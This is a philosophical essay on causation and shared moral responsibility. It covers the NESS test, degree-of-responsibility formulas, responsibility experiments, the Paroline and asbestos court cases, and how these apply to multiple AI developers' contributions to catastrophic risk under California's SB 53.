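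When herders ruin a shared pasture, Braham and van Hees hold each of them responsible if his animals helped to ruin it and he could reasonably have grazed fewer. But a herder doesn't have to keep all his cows at home if his family would starve. Similarly, a driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker is not responsible for the people hurt in the bank robbery that follows, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life.

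The condition can even excuse people who did make a difference. In an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, three workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works, and whether they can bear the loss, and the pay cut goes ahead if each question gets a majority of yes votes. Each worker votes no on a different question, so all three oppose the pay cut, but it goes ahead because each question gets two yes votes. Any of them could have stopped it by changing a single yes to a no. Pettit concludes that the group is responsible but no individual is. Braham and van Hees reply that all three workers are responsible if they could reasonably be expected to vote against their real opinions, and that otherwise none of them is.

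George could have avoided being a cause of the research by turning down the job, so whether he is responsible depends on whether it was reasonable to demand that he refuse. Braham and van Hees leave such questions to a fuller moral theory, but they allow the answer to depend on what other people are doing. If refusing would have put someone far more dangerous in charge of the laboratory, perhaps it was not reasonable to demand it.

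### Two buttons

Braham and van Hees assume that nobody is responsible for an outcome unless they were a cause of it. This seems right in ordinary cases. If two people shoot at a man and only one bullet hits him, the person who missed is to blame for trying to kill him but not for his death. But Sartorio (2004) argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that the assumption is false.

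A chemical leak will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They can't communicate, but each knows what to do. Both decide to keep reading their magazines, and the plant explodes. Sartorio thinks both are responsible. If they weren't, each could excuse himself by pointing out that the other did nothing either, and nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened because they both behaved badly.

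Now suppose that a machine controls the second button, and the button sticks. The remaining worker keeps reading, as before. He is at fault for not trying, but Sartorio thinks that he is not responsible for the explosion and that his failure to press his button did not cause it. She compares him to someone who watches a child drown without attempting a rescue, unaware that sharks would have blocked a rescue. But whether a person or a machine failed to press the second button can't affect what the first worker caused. So if his failure was not a cause when the button stuck, it was not a cause when his colleague was reading either, yet in that case he is responsible. Sartorio explains his responsibility by arguing that the workers' joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and that he shares responsibility for that joint failure.

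A defender of the NESS test can say that the worker's failure was a cause even when the other button stuck. Once the chemical had leaked, one unpressed button was enough for an explosion, whatever happened to the other. Sartorio objects that the same reasoning would make the bystander's failure to swim a cause of the child's death, even with sharks and any number of other obstacles in the way. She fears that almost any omission would then count as a cause of almost anything that followed.

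Accepting the NESS verdict raises another problem. The worker could have avoided being a cause by pressing his own button, so Braham and van Hees would apparently have to hold him responsible for the explosion even when the other button was stuck. Sartorio avoids this result, but only by treating a human failure as morally different from a mechanical one, a difference she notes Parfit seems to deny. Her distinction has some support in law, which can excuse a polluter if nature would have done the same damage but not if another polluter would have. Although the two views disagree about causation, both imply that when two workers are negligent, neither is excused by the other's negligence. Sartorio's argument here is about failures to act, so it gives no reason to deny that the ten people behind the boulder were causes.

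### Soap and watches

Shoppers often have even less to do with a harm than the worker whose colleague's button stuck. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, assumes that one purchase doesn't change how a producer behaves, and adds that shoppers don't cause harm in the way that voters cause an election result. He says that farm animals are generally treated better in Australia and New Zealand, even though people there buy meat much as Americans do. He therefore puts most of the blame for cruelty on American farms on the producers and on government policy. A general rule against complicity would not help explain why some purchases are wrong, because it would forbid almost all of them. Oil companies routinely violate people's rights, and nearly everything in the shops was transported using oil.

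Budolfson proposes that the reason against an act is stronger the more essential the harm is to it. He compares soap that the Nazis made from the bodies of their victims with ordinary watches made under the same regime. Buying either one today would not help the Nazis or hurt anyone. But there is a strong reason to avoid buying only the soap, because its manufacture depended on the killings and the watch's did not. If criminals control the trade in avocados, buying one need not be seriously wrong, since avocados can be grown without criminals. How essential the harm is depends on how different the world would have to be for someone to do the same thing without the harm behind it.

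This fits many intuitions, partly because Budolfson designed it to. He says considered judgments about particular cases should determine which differences count most, so the measure can't independently check those judgments. The measure does help explain why George's case seems more troubling than Susan's. Chemical weapons research is meant to produce something that kills people, whereas tipping garden waste into a river is usually harmless if few people do it. But the proposal doesn't show that contributing is what matters, because someone who buys the soap today contributes nothing to killings that happened long ago.

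Chappell is therefore right about benefits that are already secure, since nobody has much reason to become one more cause of them. There does seem to be a reason not to contribute to a harm, even one that would happen anyway, and it seems strong enough to outweigh convenience but not the saving of lives. It is uncertain whether that reason comes from the contribution itself. It is clearer that if George freely takes the job, knowing what the research is for, he can't excuse himself just by saying that his rival would have done it. He would have to show that refusing was too much to ask, or that he took the job to make the weapons less deadly.

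## How large each contributor's share is

George might also say in his defence that his part in the harm was small. A voter in a landslide or the owner of one of the seven factories could say the same. All three would be assuming that causing comes in degrees, so that one person can be more of a cause of something than another.

Philosophers disagree about whether causal contributions can be larger or smaller. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) lists several who think they can. Alex Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that a wrongdoer should pay for a loss only to the degree that her wrongdoing contributed to it, which assumes that contributions come in degrees. Sartorio has argued that causation does not come in degrees. A sceptic can say that talk of larger contributions is really about something else, such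 as how much poison each factory released into a river. If one factory released twice as much as another, it doesn't follow that it was twice as much a cause of the dead fish.

Halpern notes that every definition of causation he knows, including his own, is all-or-nothing. He therefore keeps causation all-or-nothing and separately measures what he calls a degree of responsibility.

### Two formulas

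Halpern worked out this measure with Hana Chockler in 2004. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 0 if the act was not a cause and 1/(k+1) if it was, where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. The formula quantifies an idea similar to Nye and colleagues' claim that a vote helps less in a landslide.

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. If five of his supporters had voted for his rival, he would have won by 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have changed the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. In the case of the seven factories, any one factory's unit would be decisive only if two others had kept their valves shut, so each factory's degree is 1/3.

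Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, start from the NESS test instead. They count the sufficient sets in which an act is a necessary element, and divide by the total of these counts for everyone involved:

share of act i = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nᵢ is the number of sets to which act i is necessary, and m is the number of acts. Each of the seven factories is necessary to fifteen sets of five. The total for all seven is 105, so each factory's share is 15/105, or 1/7. The formula generalises the Penrose–Banzhaf index, a standard way to measure each voter's power under a given set of voting rules.

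| Case | 1/(k+1), for each contributor | Sum for all contributors | Share of sufficient sets, for each contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven factories, five needed | 1/3 | 7/3 | 1/7 |
| Five factories, five needed | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |
| Election won 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1/11 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |

The figures in the last column always add up to one, because the formula divides by the total. The figures in the second column usually don't, and there is no reason they should. When five factories release exactly enough poison to kill the fish, each manager could have saved the fish by closing a valve, even though the other four could have done the same.

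Kaiserman defends the general point in *Responsibility and the "Pie Fallacy"* (2021). The fallacy is to think that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger share for one person leaves less for the rest. He argues that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends on her, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. If he is right, a wrongdoer can't reduce her blame by finding more people to share it. This would undermine Ridge's defence of voting for hopeless candidates, which relied on dividing a group's blame among its members.

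The first formula doesn't divide a fixed total of responsibility among the contributors, but it still lets them reduce their own degrees of responsibility by adding more contributors. If a thousand factories each released a unit of poison into the river and five units were enough, each factory's degree of responsibility would be 1/996. The managers could reduce their degrees further by inviting more polluters to the river. The but-for test has a more serious version of this problem when a sixth factory is added. The problem doesn't matter if the formula is only meant to measure how close each act came to being decisive, but it is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of blame.

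Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the average of a person's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely she thought each situation was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A factory manager who thinks it equally likely that four or six other factories will pollute has a degree of blame of 2/3, the average of 1 and 1/3.

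Halpern points out that one can also calculate a person's degree of blame from the beliefs they ought to have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without having heard of its fatal side effect has a degree of blame of 0 by his own beliefs, but a high one if he should have read about it. Neither calculation accounts for whether the person cared about the victim or could reasonably have acted differently, both of which matter to blame in the ordinary sense.

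The first formula is also a poor guide to the size of a contribution. Suppose two people control blocks of eight votes and three votes, both support the same candidate, and six votes are enough to win. If people can split their blocks, the person with three votes has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because her votes would be decisive if the other person divided his equally. Her degree would still be 1/2 if she had one vote and he had a thousand. Halpern suggests instead counting how many of the possible changes to his votes would make hers decisive. In the original example, three of the eight would, so her degree would be 3/8. He calls the standard definition naive and accepts that different purposes may require different versions.

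### How people judge committee votes

Goldman gave no way of calculating a voter's partial credit for a result. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tried to supply one in 2015, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, by finding out how people assign responsibility. They recruited 208 people in the United States through an online marketplace and showed them votes by imaginary committees of three or five politicians. They varied the number of votes a policy needed, the party that supported it, and each member's party and vote. This gave 170 situations, of which each participant saw 17. For each one, participants rated how responsible a member was for the result, from 0 to 100. The researchers asked only about members who had voted for the winning side.

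Participants gave a member more responsibility the closer that member's vote came to being decisive, as the 1/(k+1) formula predicts. But they also gave more to members who voted differently from most of the committee, a factor the formula doesn't include. When a policy failed, they held members who voted against it more responsible if their own party supported it. When a policy passed, a member's party made no significant difference.

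A statistical model explained 54 per cent of the variation in the average ratings using how close each vote was to being decisive and how expected it was. When the model used how much the policy had needed the member's vote in advance, instead of how expected the vote was, it explained 33 per cent.

In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues offer an explanation of why expectations matter. If a Democrat votes against a policy that her party supports, observers can't attribute her vote to party loyalty, so they infer something about her own character or preferences. On this theory, people judge responsibility by combining that inference with an estimate of how important the vote was.

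In their first experiment, forty people rated how surprising and how important particular votes were. They rated a single yes vote, when only one was required, 22 points more important than one of five yes votes when all five were required. Both votes were decisive, so the 1/(k+1) formula gives them the same value. Braham and van Hees's measure gives the first vote 1 and the second 1/5, which at least fits the direction of the ratings. But participants also rated votes as more important the closer they were to being decisive. They rated a decisive vote about 20 points more important than one that was a single change away from being decisive, and rated that vote 32 points more important than one four changes away.

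The second experiment appears to be a new analysis of the 2015 data, since the number of participants, their average age and the 170 situations are the same. It doesn't count as a replication, but it compares the two parts of the theory. Langenhoff and colleagues measured causal role by combining closeness to being decisive with the number of people who had voted for the winning side. Causal role alone predicted the average ratings well, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation for surprise alone was only 0.37, and adding surprise to causal role raised the correlation only to 0.77. So people judging ordinary policy votes seem to rely mostly on causal role.

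The third experiment tested whether this changes when the vote is morally objectionable. The researchers recruited 314 people and analysed the answers of 236, leaving out those who failed an attention check or did not judge the policy as the researchers intended. One group read about a committee that changed the font of government documents to Arial. The other two read about one that brought back corporal punishment in schools. One of these two groups rated how responsible each supporter was, and the other rated how wrong it was to vote in favour.

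| Policy and question | Average rating | Estimated gain when a vote goes from one change away to decisive |
|---|---|---|
| New font: how responsible? | 66 | 19 points |
| Corporal punishment: how responsible? | 78 | 4 points |
| Corporal punishment: how wrong? | 89 | None |

Causal role had a much smaller effect in votes on corporal punishment than in votes on the font, and the estimated effect of a vote being closer to decisive was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Participants still held each supporter slightly less responsible when more people voted in favour. Langenhoff and colleagues interpret the smaller effect as a shift towards judging character. That is plausible, but they did not ask participants in this experiment what they inferred about anyone's character. They had also excluded people who didn't think corporal punishment was bad, so the results describe how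 people judge votes they themselves condemn.

The number of other supporters had no detectable effect on how wrong the vote seemed. People can apparently think that a committee member had a small share in the result and still condemn her vote as strongly as if she had decided it alone. This suggests that "everyone else voted for it too" is a weak defence against the charge of acting wrongly, though it doesn't prove that people are right to judge her this way.

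### One possessor among thousands

Courts can't leave the size of a contribution vague when they have to turn it into a sum of money. Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than one, but a victim should not receive more than she lost. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a case about child sexual abuse images in which Kennedy wrote the opinion for five of the nine justices.

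A woman known in court as Amy was eight and nine when her uncle abused her and photographed the abuse. Therapy had apparently helped her recover, but at seventeen she learned that people were trading the pictures online. Thousands of people had obtained them. One of them, Doyle Paroline, pleaded guilty in 2009 to possessing 150 to 300 images of abused children, including two of Amy. She asked him for almost $3.4 million, mainly for lost income but also for future treatment. Federal law requires such offenders to pay the "full amount of the victim's losses". But both sides agreed that Amy did not know who Paroline was, and that none of her losses came from knowing about him in particular.

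The trial court awarded the victim nothing, because the government couldn't show which losses she would have avoided if Paroline had not possessed her pictures. The appeal court held that each possessor was liable for all her losses from the trade in them. The Supreme Court rejected both answers and held that Paroline owed an amount that matched his relative role in causing her losses, which should be neither severe nor merely token. It left the figure to the lower courts.

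Keren-Paz and Wright (2019) note in *Liability For Mass Sexual Abuse* that all the justices agreed that Paroline's offence failed the but-for test. Amy would probably have suffered less if ten people had seen the pictures instead of thousands, but nobody could show that she would have suffered less without his offence. The offence was not enough by itself either, since a single viewer would hardly have caused such severe harm.

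The majority then considered two looser tests. The aggregate but-for test is met if a group's conduct, taken together, was necessary for the harm. The other test was the Third Restatement's idea of causal sets. In the Court's example, three people lean on a car and push it off a cliff, and each is a cause even though any two would have been enough. Applied strictly to Amy's case, this reasoning makes every possessor a cause of all her losses. The majority did not want one man to bear the consequences of what thousands had done, and it called these tests "a kind of legal fiction". But it also said it was "indisputable" that Paroline was part of what caused her losses, and it relied on that to order him to pay something.

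Wright, who had advised Amy's lawyers without charge, recognised his own test here. The three people leaning on the car are like the seven factories, and so are the viewers whose conduct together was enough to cause Amy's trauma. Keren-Paz and Wright argue that the Court therefore used the NESS test while calling it a fiction, and confused it with the aggregate test. The aggregate test concerns a group's conduct as a whole, whereas the NESS test requires proof that each defendant was a cause. As the Court stated it, the aggregate test also applies only when the but-for test would excuse everyone in the group. In Amy's case, the but-for test would not excuse the uncle, because without him there would have been no pictures.

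Their criticism explains why the majority's position seems unstable. If Paroline did not really contribute to Amy's losses, it is hard to see why he should pay for any of them. If he did, the remaining question is how to divide the losses among the contributors, and his contribution is real however many others there were. Keren-Paz and Wright think the Court denied causation to deal with a worry about fairness. The worry is reasonable, but the Court could have limited what Paroline owed without casting doubt on whether he was a cause.

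The two dissents were more consistent. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, would have awarded nothing, because Paroline's share of the losses was unknowable. Justice Sotomayor would have let Amy recover the full amount from any possessor. In her view, each possessor was among the causes of all her losses, so he would not be paying for losses that only other people had caused.

Keren-Paz and Wright go further than Roberts and say the shares don't exist. At any moment Amy was in a single state of distress to which all the offenders had contributed, and no part of it can be attributed to Paroline alone. English courts do try to divide the harm in diseases like asbestosis, which gets worse with each exposure, by charging each employer only for the harm it added. If courts treated Amy's distress this way, later viewers would owe little or nothing, while earlier ones would owe far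 more for the same conduct.

The two formulas would not have given the Court a figure either, because both depend on how many viewers were enough to cause the trauma, and nobody could say. The Court instead gave judges seven rough guideposts. Some concern what the offender did, such as how many images he had and whether he passed them on. Others concern how many people were involved, including offenders whom the police may never catch.

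In a later case, Michael Monzel had possessed one picture of Amy. He argued that he should pay $100, while Amy asked for her entire loss. *United States v. Monzel* (Millett, 2019) recounts that the trial judge first ordered him to pay $5,000, although she had no doubt that he had caused more harm than that. After an appeal, the judge awarded nothing because the government could only speculate about his share. Following the Paroline decision, she settled on $7,500.

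The appeal court approved this sum, although nobody had calculated it by dividing Amy's losses among offenders. It was about one 432nd of her general losses, which the judge had put at $3,243,195. The government knew of 197 earlier orders in Amy's favour, and an equal split among those offenders and Monzel would have been more than $16,000 each. But by 2009 police had found her pictures in more than 3,200 American cases, and a split among that many would have been about $1,000 each. Millett held that judges may disregard estimates of the number of offenders, but should not normally disregard what the particular offender did.

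Small shares also make it hard for a victim to recover her losses. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, Amy had won orders against about 180 offenders but had received only about 40 per cent of what she was owed, and one man had paid more than three quarters of that. Keren-Paz and Wright propose a compromise for such cases that would consider both the harm an offender's conduct would probably have caused by itself or alongside that of only a few others, and the victim's need for full and prompt compensation.

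In 2018, Congress passed an act named after Amy and two other victims that wrote the Court's basic approach into the statute but set a minimum payment of $3,000. An offender must now pay at least that much, however many other people had the same pictures.

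## Contributing to a risk rather than to a harm

Amy had already suffered her losses when courts began to ask who had contributed to them. Many of the harms people fear most from AI have not happened and may never happen. If a catastrophe never happens, nobody contributed to it, but several people may still have contributed to a risk by together exposing others to danger.

### Five developers and one danger

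Suppose five developers each run a new kind of AI system. Because of the way these systems interact, there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe within ten years if at least three developers run one. There is no risk with fewer than three, and a fourth or fifth developer does not increase the risk.

If any one developer withdraws, the other four still create a 2 per cent risk. The head of each company can therefore truthfully say that shutting down her system would make nobody safer. However, any three of the systems are enough to create the risk, but two are not. Each developer belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three, and none of those six groups could create the risk without it. So under the NESS test, all five developers are causes of the risk.

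Now suppose instead that the systems don't interact, and each one adds 0.4 percentage points.

| Developers running the system | Risk if three are enough | Risk if each adds 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |

With all five running, the total risk is the same in both versions, but in the second, a developer who withdraws lowers it to 1.6 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, withdrawing saves 40,000 lives on average. Someone who thinks that only making a difference matters can therefore easily explain, without the NESS test or any other account of contribution, why the developer has a reason to withdraw.

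The same is often true of the first version, because developers may not know what the others will do. Suppose one of them thinks there is a one in ten chance that exactly two others will run the system. Running her own then has a one in ten chance of raising the risk from zero to 2 per cent, an average increase of 0.2 percentage points. If she is sure that at least three others will go ahead, she no longer has this reason not to run hers. Gunnemyr and Touborg's account would still give her a reason when all five are running, because if she withdrew, removing the risk would take two more withdrawals instead of three.

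Real estimates of AI risk are much less tidy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various risks were to lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths. Their average estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, assuming that nobody added new safeguards, was 21.5 per cent, which is a summary of opinion rather than a measured frequency. The experts also held developers and governing bodies most responsible for addressing the risks. One element of responsibility in the study was causal influence, which an actor has if their failure to act "allows the harm to materialize". Read strictly, that describes none of the five developers when three are enough, because the danger remains whichever one of them acts.

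### Chance and sufficient sets

The NESS test has a problem if we apply it to the catastrophe instead of the risk. Three systems are not enough for a catastrophe, because ninety-eight times in a hundred no catastrophe occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts based on sufficiency are incompatible with real chance, because nothing can be part of a sufficient condition for an event that was not determined to occur. So if the five systems did produce a catastrophe by pure chance, the test would wrongly imply that it had no causes.

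Some philosophers say instead that a cause raises the probability of its effect. This account works well when each developer adds 0.4 points. But its simplest form fails when three systems are enough, because no developer raises the probability above the level the other four have already created. The but-for test has the same fault, except that it concerns outcomes rather than probabilities.

Treating the risk as the outcome avoids both problems. Three systems are enough to guarantee a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe, though not the catastrophe itself, and that chance exists whether or not the catastrophe happens. The three systems are therefore a sufficient set for the risk, and the reasoning is the same as in the case of the seven factories and the poisoned river.

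One might object that the risk isn't real in the way that poison in a river is. If the laws of nature are deterministic, it is already settled whether the systems will cause a catastrophe, and the figure of 2 per cent only reflects what people don't know. But many familiar risks are like this. When a man spins the cylinder of a revolver and aims it at somebody, the bullet is by then either under the hammer or not, and he is still plainly taking a risk with her life. What seems to matter is the evidence available to the person deciding. The cost of this reply is that developers with different evidence may disagree about whether there is any risk for them to contribute to. (Determinism does make it easier to apply the test to the catastrophe itself, because if one came, some set of conditions must have been enough for it.)

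### Danger that comes to nothing

Suppose ten years pass without a catastrophe. Some people may have worried, but nobody has lost anything else, so it is hard to see who could complain. They would generally have no claim under the English law of negligence, because a claimant has to show that she suffered damage. In 2007, Britain's highest court rejected claims from workers whose lungs had harmless marks on the lining caused by asbestos. The workers also faced a higher risk of serious disease, but they could not claim for that risk alone.

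People can owe each other more than compensation, however. If the chamber is empty when Barry and Øverland's Tom fires his revolver, the man he aimed at is unhurt but surely has a complaint, because Tom risked the man's life without his consent. Tom also had to decide before anyone knew which chamber would come up, so luck can't affect whether he should have pulled the trigger, although it can affect what he owes the man afterwards.

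Some risks do not wrong the people exposed to them. Otherwise, it would always be wrong to drive to the shops. Pedestrians accept the tiny danger from each passing car partly because they benefit from roads too. AI differs from driving even if, as a developer might say, everyone will benefit from it in the same way. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is far greater than the danger from one car, and most of the people it threatens have had no say.

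Even if such a risk does wrong people, Tom with his revolver resembles only the developers who each add 0.4 points, which is like firing a revolver with one bullet in 250 chambers. When three systems are enough and all five are running, a developer is more like Tom adding his garden waste to fifty other loads that would drown Robinson anyway. Treating the risk as the outcome explains how the developer can be among its causes, but we still need a reason to think that contributing matters when it doesn't change the outcome.

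Barry's argument from compensation is little help here, because a danger that never causes harm leaves no loss for the five developers to compensate. His argument that a rescuer may impose greater burdens on contributors than on bystanders is more useful. By the same reasoning, if somebody has to pay to remove the danger from the five systems, it seems fair to charge the developers first, even though each can say that her own system makes no difference.

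### Asbestos and shares of a risk

Courts have occasionally made people pay for adding to a risk, though usually only after the harm has occurred. The best-known English cases concern mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. In the House of Lords' *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), Lord Hoffmann explains that a single exposure probably causes the disease. More exposure makes the disease more likely, just as more spins of a roulette wheel make it more likely that a given number will come up. A worker who breathed asbestos at two firms usually can't prove whose dust made him ill, so he can't satisfy the but-for test against either.

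In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the judges made an exception that allowed such workers to sue any employer who had wrongfully exposed them to asbestos. Lord Bingham pointed out that otherwise an employer could escape all liability for mesothelioma by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere. The employer would avoid responsibility much as the two factories would by doubling their poison.

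Fairchild left open how much each employer should pay. Mr Barker had worked with asbestos for six weeks at one company in 1958, for some months at another in 1962, and for several short periods as a self-employed plasterer. He died of mesothelioma in 1996. The first company was insolvent, so the lower courts ordered the second, by then called Corus, to pay for the whole loss, less 20 per cent for Barker's own carelessness.

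The House of Lords held that Corus should pay only according to its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if the law holds an employer liable for creating a risk, the risk is the damage the employer caused. Unlike a case of cancer, a risk is easy to divide among several employers. Someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of the prize than someone who buys one. He thought it fair to make a person who caused a harm pay for all of it, but not a person who only may have caused it.

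He found a parallel in American cases about DES, a drug that injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. About 300 manufacturers had sold it over twenty-four years, and the daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. Courts in California and New York therefore divided liability among the manufacturers by their share of the national market.

Dividing the liability can leave victims with very little. Mr Patterson, another worker in the Barker appeals, had four negligent employers, and the two insolvent ones accounted for 83 per cent of the period of exposure. If each employer's share of the risk were proportional to the length of exposure, his family could recover only about 17 per cent of their loss. Parliament reversed this part of the decision the same year. The UK Supreme Court later explained in Sienkiewicz v Greif that anyone who wrongfully exposes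 a person to a significant quantity of asbestos, and so materially increases the risk of mesothelioma, is now liable for the whole loss if that person develops the disease.

In *Barker v Corus*, Lord Hoffmann came close to treating a risk as an outcome in its own right. But Kramer (2006), in an email to other lawyers about the case, notes that even on Hoffmann's view, the worker had to develop the disease before anyone was liable. The year before *Barker*, the same court had refused to let a patient recover damages for a lower chance of survival after his doctor was slow to diagnose his cancer, partly because allowing the claim would have extended the rule to all medical negligence.

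The asbestos cases also resemble the easier version of the developers' case, since every exposure adds to the danger. In Fairchild, Lord Rodger treated it as essential that the employer had materially increased the risk to the worker. When any three systems are enough and all five are running, no developer increases the risk, so the exception would not obviously cover any of them. The judges in the asbestos cases did not know which employer had made the difference, whereas everyone knows that none of the five developers does.

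### The definition in California's AI law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes duties before any harm occurs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect this year, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes safety standards chosen by the state and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, but these proposals are not yet law.

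*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, whether or not any harm results. The Act treats harm from such a risk separately, as a critical safety incident, which developers must generally report within fifteen days.

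A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, "will materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
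- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Strictly, this defines the risk of contributing to a harm, not contributing to a risk. To apply it to the five developers, we have to imagine that a catastrophe of the kind it describes has happened and ask what part each system had in it. The Act's list of definitions does not include "materially contribute". If the phrase means roughly what "material contribution" meant in the case of the worker who inhaled silica dust, each system could have had a part, and each developer would be running a risk that the Act covers. If a court insisted on the but-for test, each developer could reply that the other four had created the same danger without her.

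The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this wording with New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill and required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance would hardly meet that standard, even if a single developer had created the entire risk.

SB 53 makes a concession to developers who say that their models change nothing. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI model that the Act regulates. A developer can therefore argue that a library book contains the same instructions, but not that a rival's model would have supplied them. Some companies' own policies, however, do take rival models into account.

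## Whether one research advance is a contributing part of AI risk

SB 53 imposes duties on the companies that develop frontier models. Those companies rely on techniques that other people developed and published, sometimes years earlier. The best-known is the Transformer, a neural network design that eight Google researchers described in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Before then, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a kind of running summary. The most successful type was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A Transformer instead uses attention to compare all the words in a passage with one another at once. Nearly all recent large language models use this design or a variant of it.

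Suppose that one of today's frontier models creates some risk of a catastrophe. Whether the 2017 paper is part of what causes that risk is a separate question from whether anyone did wrong by publishing it. The conditions that were together sufficient for the risk include the paper's design, a great deal of computing power and text, and a company's decisions to train and release the model. Without the design, the company would have had the same chips and text but only older kinds of network to train. If the resulting model would have been too weak to be dangerous, the paper was a necessary element of a sufficient set, which makes it one of the causes of the risk under the NESS test.

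### How much computing an idea saves

Researchers often measure a technique by how much it reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to the amounts of computing that developers typically used in 2023 and estimated a factor of 352. They estimated a combined factor of 3,360 for all the techniques they could account for. Since these gains multiply, it is fair to compare them by their logarithms. Log 352 divided by log 3,360 is 0.72, so the switch to Transformers accounts for about 72 per cent of the combined gain.

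The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments was tiny by modern standards and few researchers have looked for the best way to train a large LSTM. But even if the true factor were a tenth of that, a company without the Transformer would have trained a far weaker model on the same chips. The paper therefore passes the test fairly easily.

Most techniques matter much less. Nearly all the others that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half the computing. Without one of them, the company would have had a slightly weaker model, which might have been just as dangerous. Such a technique resembles the quarter in the vending machine. It counts as a cause on Wright's reading, which lets us include only part of the computing in the set, but it may not count if every contribution must be included whole.

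Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the combined effect of all such ideas. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on the computing F that went into training it and on the quality b of its methods:

C = k log F + b

A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate is rough, with a plausible range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

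Such gains can come from better training text as well as new model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the publicly known methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The Transformer was already in use by 2019, so these figures don't imply that the 2017 paper contributed less. Someone who published a better way of filtering web pages may have contributed more than most people who published a new kind of network.

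### A rival three months behind

A researcher whose paper passes the test may reply that somebody else would soon have found the same technique. That would be pre-emption, not overdetermination. Suppose a team publishes a technique on 1 March, and a rival group that would have published it on 1 June reads the paper and drops the project. Every developer who later uses the technique learns it from the March paper.

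The team is then like the person who lit the early fire, and its paper is a cause of the risk from later models. The rival's paper is not a cause because nobody wrote it, just as the waste in the eighth factory's tank never reached the river.

One might object that the rival's unfinished work did exist and was enough to guarantee that someone would publish the technique by June. If we include that work in the set, the March paper no longer seems necessary. The poisoned tea raised the same difficulty, since Victoria was going to die whether or not Sharon shot her. Wright's answer applies here too. The rival's work would have led to a dangerous model, but the actual model did not come about that way.

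If the rival had still published in June, a developer could have learned the technique from both papers when either would have been enough. That would be overdetermination, as with the merging fires. The team's paper would still be a cause, and so would the rival's.

Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, warns against confusing pre-emption with cases where an act seems to make no difference because its effect is tiny. One donor's pint has a tiny effect. George's weapons research may have a large effect, but his rival's research would have had the same one. Kagan's appeal to the small chance of crossing a threshold might explain why the pint matters, but Venkatesh points out that it can't explain why George's research does. Somebody will certainly take the job, so George's taking it doesn't make the research any more likely, and the expected difference is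 zero. The inventors of the Transformer are like George. Their paper's effect clearly wasn't tiny, so if the paper made no difference, that can only be because someone else would have written it.

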